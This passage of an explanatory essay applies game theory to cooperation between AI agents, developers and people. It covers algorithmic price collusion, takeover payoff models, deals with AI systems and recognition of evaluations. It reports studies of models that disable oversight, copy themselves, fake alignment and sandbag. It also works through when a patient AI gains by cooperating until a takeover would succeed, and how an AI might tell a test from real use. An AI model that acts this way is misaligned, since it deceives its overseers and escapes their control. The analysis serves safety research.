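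Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which people wrote prompts for AI negotiators, which then held about 180,000 negotiations with each other. Warm agents, those with a friendly and appreciative manner, tended to get better results. This shows that a pleasant manner helps in bargaining, where reaching any agreement is often better for both sides than reaching none. The result is sometimes taken as further evidence that cooperative AI agents win, but warmth in a negotiation isn't cooperation in the sense of the prisoner's dilemma. A friendly negotiator can turn down bad terms, because a deal needs both sides' consent, whereas a player who cooperates with a defector gets 0 and can't refuse that outcome. The agents also didn't repeatedly choose whether to exploit a partner who could retaliate later.

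### Programs that learn from their payoffs

In a learning algorithm, payoffs do more than fill out a description, because every payoff changes how the program plays. The best-known method is Q-learning. The program keeps an estimate, Q, of how much each move is worth in each situation. After every round it updates the estimate for the move it made:

new Q = old Q + α × (payoff + δ × best Q in the next situation − old Q).

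Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ is the weight it gives to the future. The program usually picks the move with the highest estimate, but sometimes it explores by moving at random.

What a program learns to do depends heavily on whether it treats past moves as part of its situation. A program that ignores them has only two estimates, one for cooperating and one for defecting. It can't reward or punish the other player, and defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so two such programs tend to end up defecting. A program that remembers the last round can learn that its own move affects the other player's next one.

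Suppose it plays against tit-for-tat with δ = 0.9. These are the values its estimates would reach after enough practice.

| | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat is about to cooperate | 30 | 29.3 |
| Tit-for-tat is about to defect | 27 | 25.3 |

Cooperating is better in both situations, but only slightly in the first. Early results also make defecting look better to the learner. If all estimates start at 0 and α is 0.1, its first attempts against a cooperating partner raise the estimate to 0.3 for cooperation and 0.5 for defection. The learner sees the gain from defecting immediately, but sees the loss only after it has learned that the second situation is worse. If it stops exploring too early, it may never learn this.

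Two learners face a harder problem, because each is learning about a partner who keeps changing. Even if both discover a cooperative strategy, exploration can disrupt their cooperation. Suppose both have settled on cooperating only after a round in which both cooperated, but each still explores by moving at random in 10% of rounds. A player who means to defect then cooperates by accident 5% of the time. Mutual defection ends only when both do this in the same round, which takes 400 rounds on average. Cooperation then lasts only about ten rounds before one of them defects by accident. Over a long game, they cooperate with each other in about 2.5% of rounds. If exploration fades out, they will most likely be defecting when it does.

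Learners that find a more forgiving strategy can do much better. Anwar and Georgalos describe an experiment in which changing the chance of another round and the reward for cooperating affected algorithms and people in similar ways. But the algorithms used different strategies from people and cooperated less when cooperation was risky.

### When cooperation harms people outside the game

Two shops that compete for the same customers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by undercutting the other, but both earn less if both cut prices than if neither does. For the shops, "cooperation" means keeping prices high.

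Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that Q-learning programs can learn this kind of cooperation. In their simulated market, the programs set prices repeatedly and could see each other's recent prices. They couldn't communicate, and nobody had programmed them to collude, but they learned to charge more than competing sellers would. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other did the same, and both then gradually raised their prices back to the high level. The programs had learned to punish a price cut temporarily, like the patient players in the folk theorem.

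Language models can do the same without long training. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in 2024 that pricing agents based on GPT-4 quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and that small, innocent-looking changes in their instructions could greatly affect how high those prices were. There is also some evidence from real markets. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and inferred from the pattern of price changes which stations had adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it. Such cases are difficult for competition law, which mainly targets firms that agree to fix prices.

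The usual payoff table leaves customers out. Suppose each cooperative move, a decision not to undercut, costs customers 3 points.

| | Sellers' combined payoff | Customers' loss | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| One cooperates | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Both defect | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Mutual cooperation is best for the sellers but worst for everyone taken together. The game theory has the same thresholds and punishments as before. A proof that two players can sustain cooperation does not show whether other people should want them to.

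This also complicates proposals to make AI agents care about others. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue that rules and contracts can't cover every situation, so self-interested agents will sometimes fall short of the best result for the group even under the best available rules. They prove that this loss remains when the rules can't distinguish between situations that call for different actions, and that agents with enough concern for each other can avoid it. In their tests with language models, such agents also managed shared resources better than selfish ones did.

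In their model, an agent values its own payoff plus λ times the combined payoff of all the agents. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 6λ and defecting against one is worth 5 + 5λ, so cooperation is at least as good when λ is 2 or more. Against a defector, the threshold is only 1/3. Two pricing agents with λ = 2 would therefore be willing to keep prices high even in a single round.

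If the combined payoff includes the customers' losses, the result reverses. Keeping prices high against a cooperator is then worth 3 + 0λ and undercutting is worth 5 + 2λ, so no amount of concern makes high prices attractive. Agents that care about the wrong group can do more harm than selfish agents, because selfish sellers would have competed.

Researchers reported in 2026 that AI agents working in pairs may jointly disregard their instructions, so the people left out may include those the agents are supposed to serve.

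## Does repetition give a powerful AI a reason to cooperate with its developer?

Repetition gives an AI a reason to cooperate with its developer only while the developer can respond to a defection and has something the AI wants. An AI that could take away the developer's power to respond could make a final defection and keep what it gained, an option that the repeated prisoner's dilemma leaves out.

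The proof that patient players can cooperate assumes that the game continues after a defection, that each player can punish the other, that both gain from mutual cooperation, and that the payoffs describe each player's actual, stable goals. An AI and its developer only partly meet these conditions.

### Do an AI and its developer fit the theorem?

In the standard game, a player who defects gains at once and loses in later rounds. Minor defections by an AI fit this pattern. If the AI hides a mistake and the developer finds out, the developer can check its work more closely or give it less freedom, and the game continues. Major defections don't fit, because the game can end. A developer who deletes an AI ends the game for the AI, and an AI that escapes all human control may end it for the developer.

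Repetition can restrain both a developer and an AI only while each can make the other worse off, and their power to do so is also unequal. A developer can restrict, retrain or switch off today's systems if it notices that something is wrong. An AI can refuse a task or do it badly, but the developer can train another one. A developer whose AI can't retaliate is like a player whose opponent always cooperates, and that player does better by defecting. If the AI became so powerful that nobody could punish it, the AI would be the one that did better by defecting.

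A threat also works only if the other player still has something to lose. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) apply game theory to conflict between people and AI. They point out that an AI that already expects its owner to shut it down has little reason to fear further penalties.

They also give a reason to doubt that a developer always gains from cooperating. A system whose goals overlap with the developer's by 40% is worth much less to the developer than one whose goals overlap by 80%, so the developer may do better by replacing the first system, however well it has behaved. For the AI to gain from cooperating, it has to want something the developer can provide, such as computing power.

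The condition about goals is the hardest to check. The theorem matters for an AI with lasting goals that differ from its developer's. An AI that cared only about finishing its current task would not care what happened in later rounds. One that fully shared its developer's aims would face no dilemma, so it would cooperate even in a single round.

Retraining can change those goals. For the current AI, δ therefore depends partly on the chance that a system with the same goals will still be running in the next round. If the developer has a 45% chance of replacing or retraining it each round, δ can be at most 0.55. Cooperation is then at best barely an equilibrium, and δ falls short of 0.6, the stricter threshold that accounts for strategic uncertainty.

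The evidence that current AI systems have lasting goals of their own is mixed. Salib and Goldstein cite tests by Alexander Meinke and colleagues in which models introduced subtle mistakes and tried to disable oversight and copy themselves to other servers. The models were pursuing goals they had been given in the tests, so the results show that they can pursue a goal strategically but not that they have lasting goals of their own. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues found that a model may hide its aims during training and testing, which is closer to evidence of lasting goals.

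### A defection that can end the game

Suppose an AI can either cooperate with its developer or try to take over. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the AI gets 3 points a round for cooperating. If it attempts a takeover and succeeds, which happens with probability q, it gets V points a round forever. If the attempt fails, the developer shuts the AI down and it gets 0 from then on.

Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1−δ), and attempting a takeover is worth qV/(1−δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

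3/(1−δ) ≥ qV/(1−δ), or 3 ≥ qV.

The continuation probability cancels out of the comparison because a successful takeover, like cooperation, pays off every round. In the ordinary game, patience favors cooperation because the gain from defecting comes only once. If V is 5 and q is 70%, attempting a takeover is worth 35 points against 30 for cooperation at δ = 0.9, and 350 against 300 at δ = 0.99.

| Payoff per round after a takeover (V) | Highest chance of success at which cooperation is as good |
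|---|---|
| 5 | 60% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Patience can even favour a takeover, because a more patient AI gives more weight to the later gains that make up for an initial loss. Suppose qV is 4 and the AI loses 5 points at the start by attempting a takeover. At δ = 0.7, cooperation is worth 10 points and the takeover about 8.3. At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and the takeover 35.

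The example so far assumes that the developer keeps the AI running for as long as it cooperates. Suppose δ is 0.99 and the developer also has a 10% chance each round of replacing a cooperative AI, a risk that a successful takeover would remove. The value of cooperation then falls from 300 to about 27.5. With V at 30, the chance of a successful takeover above which the AI would stop cooperating falls from 10% to just under 1%. A developer who often replaces cooperative AIs therefore weakens their reason to cooperate.

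The AI's chance of success, q, may also rise as it becomes more capable or as people give it more responsibility. Suppose V is 30, and q starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point each round. An immediate takeover becomes better than cooperating forever once q passes 10%, but an AI that foresees the rise does better by waiting longer. Its best plan is to cooperate until q reaches about 19% if δ = 0.9, or until success is certain, in round 100, if δ = 0.99.

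Until it attacks, the AI has the same record as an AI that would never attack. The developer sees 18 rounds of cooperation in the first case and 99 in the second, and can't predict from either record what the AI will do next. A more patient AI behaves well for longer, and its takeover is more likely to work.

### Why present law might lead to conflict

Salib and Goldstein argue that people and powerful AI systems would by default face a prisoner's dilemma over whether to attack each other. They use the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, multiplied by 1,000. The human payoff is listed first here.

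| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore the AI** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

"Attack" means doing anything that keeps the other side from pursuing its goals. For people, this includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. "Ignore" means leaving the other side alone.

Present law shapes these payoffs by treating an AI as its owner's property. The owner may delete or change it at will, with the backing of the police and courts. If a company's AI is somewhat misaligned, meaning it has goals the company doesn't want, the company loses money whenever the AI pursues them. The company therefore has a reason to replace the AI, and the AI has a reason to resist. The company also keeps most of the benefit of a shutdown, while everyone bears the risk that the AI retaliates.

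Each side would aim to defeat the other permanently, since an opponent who is only weakened can strike back. Repetition doesn't encourage cooperation because the game ends with the first attack. Both sides therefore attack, as they would in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

The model applies only to AI of moderate power, which would have some chance of escaping or defeating human control but would also risk losing. Salib and Goldstein assume that an attack brings a large prize, that striking is better than having to defend, and that a war between two attackers destroys more than a one-sided attack. They treat all humanity as one player and all AI systems as another. They accept that other payoffs are possible, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

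The conclusion could change if a lone attacker's payoff were different. If people and AI systems depended on each other so heavily that a lone attacker got only 2,000, each side would prefer to leave a peaceful opponent alone. Peace would then be an equilibrium, though mutual attack would remain one too.

Salib and Goldstein think that giving an AI a right not to be shut down would be a fragile remedy. In their example, people may still exploit the AI's labour, and the AI chooses between obeying and attacking. If the right raises the AI's payoff from obeying to 1,500, it prefers obeying to attacking, which would get it 1,000. People then get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone.

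If the prize for a lone attack had been 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such bargain would have been possible, because the AI would need more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000, with only 3,999 to divide. People would also be giving up something of value to honour the right, so the AI would have reason to expect them to withdraw the right later.

### Many small trades

Salib and Goldstein's main proposal is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them or their property. An AI could then agree, for example, to design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Under current law, the other party could refuse to provide the computing time, and the AI's owner could take whatever the AI received.

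Without a contract, a sale is a prisoner's dilemma, since the buyer gains by not paying and the seller by not delivering. In Salib and Goldstein's version, each side gets 3 if both keep the bargain and 1 if both break it. If only one side breaks it, that side gets 5 and the other gets 0. When a court can make a party who breaks the contract pay damages, a breach by one side instead leaves each with 2. Keeping the bargain then earns 3 rather than 2 if the other side keeps it, and 2 rather than 1 if the other side breaks it, so it is the better choice in either case, even in a single sale.

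Repeated trade then earns each side more than attacking would. Each trade gives each side 3 points, so after 1,667 trades each has more than the 5,000 points it could have won by attacking. For cooperation to last, the trades must also have no known last round.

This total ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally mean only that more trades were needed. But if δ is 0.999, all future trade is worth 3/(1−0.999) = 3,000, so no number of trades can match the prize of 5,000. Trade can match it only if δ is at least 0.9994, which may be realistic if trades are frequent. With 1,000 trades a year and a 10% yearly chance that all trade ends, δ is about 0.9999 and future trade is worth about 28,500.

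A more serious difficulty is that the model treats the prize for attacking as a one-time gain. If the captured resources instead gave the winner even 4 points a round forever, a sure victory would be worth more than trade at every δ. This is the earlier condition with q at 100% and V at 4.

In the model, an attacker also ends up with 5,000 points in total, no matter when it attacks. An AI that traded 2,000 times and then attacked would therefore give up the 6,000 points it had already earned. War might destroy much of that wealth, but probably not all of it. If the AI could keep its earlier gains, only the loss of future trade would deter it from attacking. In a three-round example in Salib and Goldstein's appendix, each trade earns 4 and a lone attack earns 10. Trading three times earns 12, while trading twice and then attacking earns 10 under their rule. If the attacker kept its earlier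 gains, it would earn 18.

Even when the model works as intended, peace is only one of its two equilibria. Salib and Goldstein describe it as a stag hunt, a game in which each player wants to cooperate if the other does, but not otherwise. If future trade is worth G, and the other side trades with probability p and otherwise attacks at once, trading is the better choice when p is above 1,000/(G−4,000).

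| Value of future trade to each side (G) | Confidence in the other side needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |
| 100,000 | 1% |

Salib and Goldstein reasonably argue that a very large gain from trade would make peace the natural choice. But if the gain were just above 5,000, each side would have to be nearly certain that the other wouldn't strike before it chose peace.

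Evidence from human affairs suggests that trade reduces violence. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general idea, but none of the people studied could gain the lasting supremacy that a powerful AI might.

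### Can anyone enforce the peace?

Salib and Goldstein reject a contract in which an AI and its developer promise not to attack each other, because nobody could enforce it. If the AI broke the contract and won, there would be no court left to hear the case and perhaps no people left to bring it.

They answer that courts need only enforce the small contracts. A judge can order a company to hand over the computing time it owes, and the prospect of many more such deals gives both sides a reason to keep the peace. But courts can settle these disputes only while both sides leave the courts in place, so the larger peace still depends on trade being worth more to both sides than victory.

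Some theorists of international relations would object that law can't restrain players powerful enough to ignore it. Salib and Goldstein reply that company managers, judges and police officers normally follow the law, so changing the law changes what millions of people do. Legal rights could also help in the stag hunt by showing the AI that people intend to trade.

Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while people could still exploit AI systems without paying them. The signal would be more believable because people would be giving up something valuable. An AI might still worry that a later government would tax away its property, since it couldn't vote. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies can't vote either, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their rights become worthless, because that would destroy the gains from trade.

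### What if the AI no longer needs people?

Trade gives an AI a reason to stay peaceful only if people have something to sell. The AI might want their land, machines or energy at first, but once it had bought those, only human labour would be left. If the AI could do every job better than people, it might seem to have no reason to hire anyone.

Salib and Goldstein reply with the economic idea of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in earnings. She does better by paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. An AI could likewise gain by paying people to maintain its servers if its computing power were worth more elsewhere. It would gain more from hiring them as its other work became more valuable.

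The result depends on which resource limits the AI. If the AI is short of computer chips, hiring people can free chips for better uses, since people don't need advanced chips to live. If it is short of energy, feeding and housing people uses energy the AI needs. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

Comparative advantage is also a limited argument because it shows only that trading with people can be better than doing everything alone. An AI that could attack would also compare trade with taking what people have. It would choose trade only if trade were worth more than victory, after allowing for the losses and risks of fighting.

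Because war destroys resources, both sides can gain from a settlement. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. War is then worth 40% of the original resources to each side, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 90%, war would be worth 72% to the AI and 8% to people, and both would gain from peace only if people's share were between 8% and 28%. If the AI were certain to win and the war destroyed nothing, no peaceful division would give the AI more than war would.

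Expected changes in power also threaten cooperation, because a developer who thinks an AI will soon be stronger has a reason to attack while it can still defeat the AI. Salib and Goldstein argue that rights that only transfer value from people to AI leave this danger in place, but that trade avoids it by creating new value. Their argument works only if the gains from trade grow at least as fast as the gains from attacking.

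They propose two ways to slow or offset that growth. The law could require AI systems to follow certain rules in return for their rights, such as not improving their own abilities without human oversight and not buying weapons or political influence. An AI with property would have something to lose, so courts could match the penalty to the offence. People could also make an attack harder or less rewarding. An off switch that works half the time would halve the AI's chance of success, and a system that would destroy advanced chip factories after a takeover would reduce what the AI gained.

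Salib and Goldstein admit that rights could also make things worse. An AI that would have attacked early and perhaps lost might instead trade for years, build up resources, and attack once it was sure to win. They still expect rights to reduce the danger overall, because in their model a moderately powerful AI without rights is almost certain to attack. Someone who thought people could control such an AI, or that it would have no lasting goals of its own, would see less benefit in granting rights and might worry more about the delayed attack.

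### Would an AI keep a promise?

Another proposal is to make a deal with an AI while people can still stop it. People would let the AI grow into a superintelligence, far more capable than any person, and in return it would promise to use a share of its resources for humanity's benefit. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against such deals.

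Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would value keeping its word as an end in itself. People often keep promises even when they would gain by breaking them. The usual explanation is that our ancestors dealt with the same people repeatedly, so evolution produced a general dislike of cheating instead of a calculation each time about whether to cheat. Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason to expect AI training, which is a different process, to produce the same instinct.

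They also think a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its word. They accept that tit-for-tat does well in repeated games, and that people usually can't be sure which meeting is their last. Sometimes, though, one side becomes so strong that the last round is obvious. European powers broke treaties with Native American peoples once those peoples could no longer resist. An AI that had outgrown human control would likewise have no later punishment to fear.

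An AI might try to solve this by binding itself in advance, but people would have to know that the commitment was real. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these people to someone buying a used car for $8,000. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing, so the purchase makes sense only if the car has at least an 80% chance of working. If the seller knows that the buyer can't tell working cars from broken ones, he can offer the broken ones.

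The AI's incentive to keep its promise depends on whether people can tell if it will. If they would release it only when it was really going to keep its promise, it would have to keep the promise to be released, but if they would release it on a hopeful guess, it could go free, break the promise and keep everything. More promises wouldn't help, since an AI that planned to cheat could make them too.

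Computer programs that can read each other's code can overcome this problem without repetition. In 2014, researchers at MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, described FairBot, a program that cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, even if different people wrote them in different programming languages. People can't examine an AI's mind in this way, and they would also need to predict how that mind would change. Sceptics add that anyone who understood an AI well enough to verify its promise could probably build one that would cooperate without a promise.

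Some critics reply that a superintelligence would have so many resources that it could give people a tiny fraction, perhaps a millionth, if it cared even slightly about them or about its promise. That is possible, but the AI would then be acting on its own preferences, not responding to repetition. The gift might also come too late for people who had already died in a conflict.

Yudkowsky and Soares allow that weaker AI systems may keep their deals, especially if training has taught them to talk like honourable people. They doubt that such a deal would bind a more capable successor, much as adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four. Salib and Goldstein agree with them more than the two pairs' conclusions suggest. They also expect cooperation to fail with an all-powerful AI, and their contracts are with weaker systems that are paid as they go. The two pairs disagree mainly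 about how long the period of weaker systems would last and how much it could achieve.

Several recent proposals focus on this earlier stage. In *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris suggested paying misaligned AI systems to reveal their misalignment or help with safety work while those systems are still unable to take over. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic committed to keeping the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. An AI that wants to keep existing then has less to lose when the company retires it, though storing its weights doesn't let it pursue its goals.

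In such deals, the AI also has to trust the developer. Suppose a takeover attempt has a 5% chance of success and success would give the AI 100 points a round, so an attempt is worth an average of 5 points a round. Cooperation gives it 3, and the developer offers extra points each round. If the AI is certain of receiving them, 2 points are enough. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that the developer will deliver them, the offer has to be 4 points, and at a 10% chance it has to be 20.

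As in the models of reputation, a good record could make such offers cheaper for a company, because it may deal with many generations of AI and later ones can learn how it treated earlier ones. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to break its promises, but they think people should keep theirs. They even object to promising ChatGPT $2,000 for a more thorough answer and never paying, which was a common trick in 2024.

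As the AI's power grows, it needs a larger reward for cooperating, even if it is certain that the developer will deliver it. With that certainty and a 50% chance of a successful takeover, the AI in this example would need 47 extra points a round to make cooperation worthwhile.

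## Does not knowing whether it is being tested make cooperation an AI's best choice?

Doubt about being tested makes cooperation an AI's best choice only if a test is likely enough, given the stakes, and the AI has reason to think the testers would reward cooperation. Some writers make the stronger claim that an AI that can never rule out a test should always cooperate. Their argument has six premises.

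1. There is a real chance that the AI is in a test, which could be anything from an ordinary safety evaluation to a simulation of its whole world.
2. The AI can never rule this out.
3. The testers would notice a defection and delete the AI, or do something about as bad.
4. The testers would reward cooperation with people.
5. The AI wants to go on existing.
6. If there is no test, cooperation costs the AI little or nothing.

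The argument doesn't need a repeated game. The punishment comes from someone outside the game, and one defection is enough to bring it on.

### How the argument developed

In *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that at least one of three statements is true. Either almost no civilisations at our level ever become able to run detailed simulations of their ancestors, or almost none of those that can want to, or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation. Anyone who rejects the first two has to conclude that they probably live in a simulation.

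Others saw that an AI might reason the same way about itself. The earliest example in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, a forum post that defends the idea, is Rolf Nelson's 2007 message on the SL4 message board. Bostrom described the idea in a short box in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and called it anthropic capture. An AI that thinks it may be in a simulation tries to behave as the simulators would want. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a summary for an online reading group, Bostrom listed this among his capability control methods, which aim to prevent harm by limiting what an AI can do. He also discussed tests that the AI doesn't know about, and honeypots, which are traps that tempt the AI to misbehave.

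The same chapter describes a scheme that needs no simulation, which John Danaher discussed for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute. The AI wants only secret codes that its developer hands over one at a time. The first gives it 99% of all the value it could ever get, the second gives it 99% of what remains, and so on. Suppose defecting always carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next code, and cooperating carries less than 1%. Cooperating then secures about 99% of the remaining value on average, while defecting secures at most about 98%, even if it guarantees every later code. The scheme makes the AI so impatient that slow plans to seize power have no appeal, whereas in the repeated prisoner's dilemma impatience destroys cooperation.

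Bostrom worried about this scheme partly because the AI may be unsure whether it is simulated. Such an AI might believe that somebody other than its developer decides what it gets, so its uncertainty can weaken the developer's influence as well as strengthen it.

Later discussion has mostly been on forums. Nate Soares replied to supporters in a post called *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. *The Simulation Gambit* is a recent and unusually bold version of the argument. Its author published a copy in December 2025 (darayat, in *Why ASIs Might Self-Align*). The essay is informal and not peer reviewed, but it sets out its payoffs, so readers can check the reasoning.

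### The payoffs in *The Simulation Gambit*

The essay's payoff table covers an AI deciding whether to join another AI in defecting. The other AI may be a honeypot that the testers control.

| | Other AI cooperates | Other AI defects | Other AI is a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 10 | −5 | 10 |
| **Defect** | 15 | 0 | −∞ |

Without the last column, this is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting is better by 5 whatever the other AI does. Cooperating is better only in the last column, which covers traps. Neither choice dominates, because defecting is still better in the other two columns, however large the loss in the last. *The Simulation Gambit* is therefore wrong to conclude that the infinite loss makes defection "a dominated strategy regardless of beliefs".

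What the third column changes is the expected value, which depends on how likely a trap is. Suppose the loss is −100 instead of −∞, and let h be the probability of a trap. Defecting gains 5 points if there is no trap and loses 110 if there is one. Cooperating is therefore better if

110h > 5(1−h), or h > 5/115.

This is about 4.3%. The threshold falls as the penalty grows.

| Payoff for defecting in a trap | Chance of a trap above which cooperation is better |
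|---|---|
| −10 | 20% |
| −100 | 4.3% |
| −1,000 | 0.5% |
| −1,000,000 | 1 in 200,000 |

Cooperation looks good here partly because defecting gains little. In the takeover example from the previous section, if victory is worth 300 points a round and the AI has an even chance of winning, cooperation is better only if the AI is at least 98% sure it is being tested.

The essay avoids this problem by assuming that an AI in the real world also does better by cooperating, since a conflict with people would waste resources. If that is true, the AI already has sufficient reason to cooperate, whether or not it is being tested. Otherwise, its best choice depends on how likely a test is.

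The essay also argues that traps become almost certain as the number of AI systems grows. If each possible accomplice has an independent 2% chance of being a trap, the chance of at least one trap among fifty is 64%. But an AI that needs only one accomplice faces a 2% risk, which is below the 4.3% threshold, so honeypots deter large conspiracies better than small ones.

### Infinite losses

An infinite loss removes the threshold, because any chance of it, even one in a trillion, outweighs every finite gain. The essay's argument therefore requires only a chance above zero. But the same property also makes the comparison unworkable.

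Developers routinely retire AI systems that have done nothing wrong. If deletion is infinitely bad for an AI, it is infinitely bad whether the AI defected or cooperated. Both choices then carry some chance of an infinite loss, so both have an expected value of −∞. A 1% chance of deletion gives the same expected value as a 99% chance, so the calculation gives no reason to cooperate. The usual axioms of expected-value reasoning exclude infinite payoffs partly for this reason.

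If the loss is finite, the AI can compare the risks again, but it also has to estimate how likely a test is. An AI might not regard its own deletion as an especially large loss. If it wants some result and other systems will carry on the work, it loses little by being switched off.

### What would the testers reward?

In the payoff table, every tester punishes defection. Suppose some testers instead reward defection and punish cooperation, perhaps because they are looking for the AI that is best at escaping control. In this reverse trap, cooperating earns −100 and defecting earns 10. If the chance of an ordinary trap is 6% and there are no reverse traps, cooperation is better, because defecting has an expected loss of 6.6 points and an expected gain of 4.7. Adding a 2% chance of a reverse trap raises the expected gain to 6.8, which makes defection slightly better. If the penalty were infinite,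 any chance of a reverse trap would make the two choices impossible to compare.

Forum writers have imagined simulators with many different aims. *Our Reality* proposes that a "paperclip maximiser", an AI that pursues a narrow goal whatever the consequences, created our universe to learn what rivals it might meet in space. Such a simulator would want a realistic sample of powerful AI systems and would have no obvious reason to favour those that are kind to people.

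Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar objection in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, another page of the online supplement to their book. They argue that an AI that worries about simulators who want it to spare people should also worry about aliens who would be upset if it did. It would also have to weigh these remote possibilities against a definite benefit, the resources that people control on Earth. The problem resembles a familiar objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God in case He exists. The objection is that a different god might punish them for that belief.

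In an addendum from January 2026, darayat accepts that simulators might reward raw capability instead of cooperation, and calls this "the weakest link". darayat replies that our history appears to have been selected for cooperation, since people survived the Cuban Missile Crisis. But anyone able to look back on the crisis will find that people survived it, whether or not simulators exist and whatever they want.

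Bostrom's later idea of a "cosmic host", meaning any beings whose preferences prevail across the universe, leaves a similar gap. *What can we say about the cosmic host* questions whether the concept is coherent. Even if it is, an AI would need to know how the host wants people treated.

A developer's wishes are easier to guess, but even ordinary tests reward different things, such as restraint in a safety test and correct answers in a test of ability. Suspecting a test can also make behaviour worse. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench* that a model that recognises a test of ability may underperform on purpose or exploit the test to cheat. It may also behave badly in a simulated situation because it concludes that its actions there have no real consequences.

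### Can the doubt last?

Suppose an AI is 90% sure it is being tested. It then sees something that is 50 times more likely in real use than in a test. The odds of a test were 9 to 1 and are now 9 to 50, so the probability falls to 9/59, or about 15%. A second, independent signal of the same strength lowers it to about 0.4%.

No number of such signals would bring the probability of being tested to zero, so the doubt is irreducible in the strict sense. But with a penalty of −100, the AI should cooperate when that probability is 15% and defect when it is 0.4%. The argument for cooperation therefore holds only if the doubt stays large.

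Developers can keep an AI unsure whether it is being tested by making tests look like real use, so that fewer signals tell them apart. Li and colleagues describe a technique that Marcus Williams and others proposed in 2025, in which testers take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have another model write a new one. Developers can also run many tests. If an AI meets a thousand fake chances to misbehave for every real one, the odds of a test start at 1,000 to 1. After the same two signals, the odds fall to 1,000 to 2,500, which is still a 29% chance.

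Rare, enormous opportunities are much harder to fake. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a proposal to train an AI in a series of larger and larger simulations, so that it is never sure it has reached the real world. They expect a very capable AI to recognize the real world anyway, because the real world contains a plausible explanation of how the AI came to exist and far more computing power than running the AI requires. If the AI made a brilliant stock trade, it might see a billion human trades in response over the next day, which its developers couldn't convincingly invent.

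These arguments are strong against tests that a present-day company could build. They are weaker against a simulation run by someone with enough computing power to reproduce all of human history, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI might worry about that a little. But the AI would know almost nothing about what whoever ran it wanted, so the worry would give it little guidance about how to behave. A possible test by its developer gives it more guidance, because it can guess what the developer wants, but it can also gather evidence about whether the developer is testing it.

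In an addendum, darayat speculates that our universe is a computation inside a black hole, with no outside that an AI could check, to make the doubt permanent. Even if that were right, it would show only that the question can't be settled. It wouldn't make a high probability reasonable or show what the simulators reward.

*The Simulation Gambit* also advises an AI in doubt to "cooperate until certain - possibly never". Meanwhile, the AI gains abilities and keeps its options open. The patient AI in the takeover example, which waits for a safe moment to attack, could follow the same advice. The advice leads to lasting cooperation only if the AI never becomes certain.

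### How well models recognise tests

Current models recognise tests fairly well, and newer ones tend to do better. Li and colleagues gave 12 models records of conversations and computer tasks, and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. A model's score was how often it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing scores 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues had found scores of up to 83% overall, and up to 95% on tasks where the model acted with some independence.

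A score of 89% is good, but it implies a much weaker signal than the 50-to-1 one in the example. If a model's ratings follow bell curves of equal width for tests and real use, the rating it gives a typical record of real use is only about 4.5 times as likely for real use as for a test. That rating would lower a 90% belief that the record is a test to about 67%. An AI that sees many separate pieces of evidence could change its belief much more.

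A model that can recognise a test when asked also may not think about it unprompted. According to Li and colleagues, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from mentioning that it suspected a test in 20% of cases to 80% during training. Models may also have suspicions that they don't mention. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for all six models studied, a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity.

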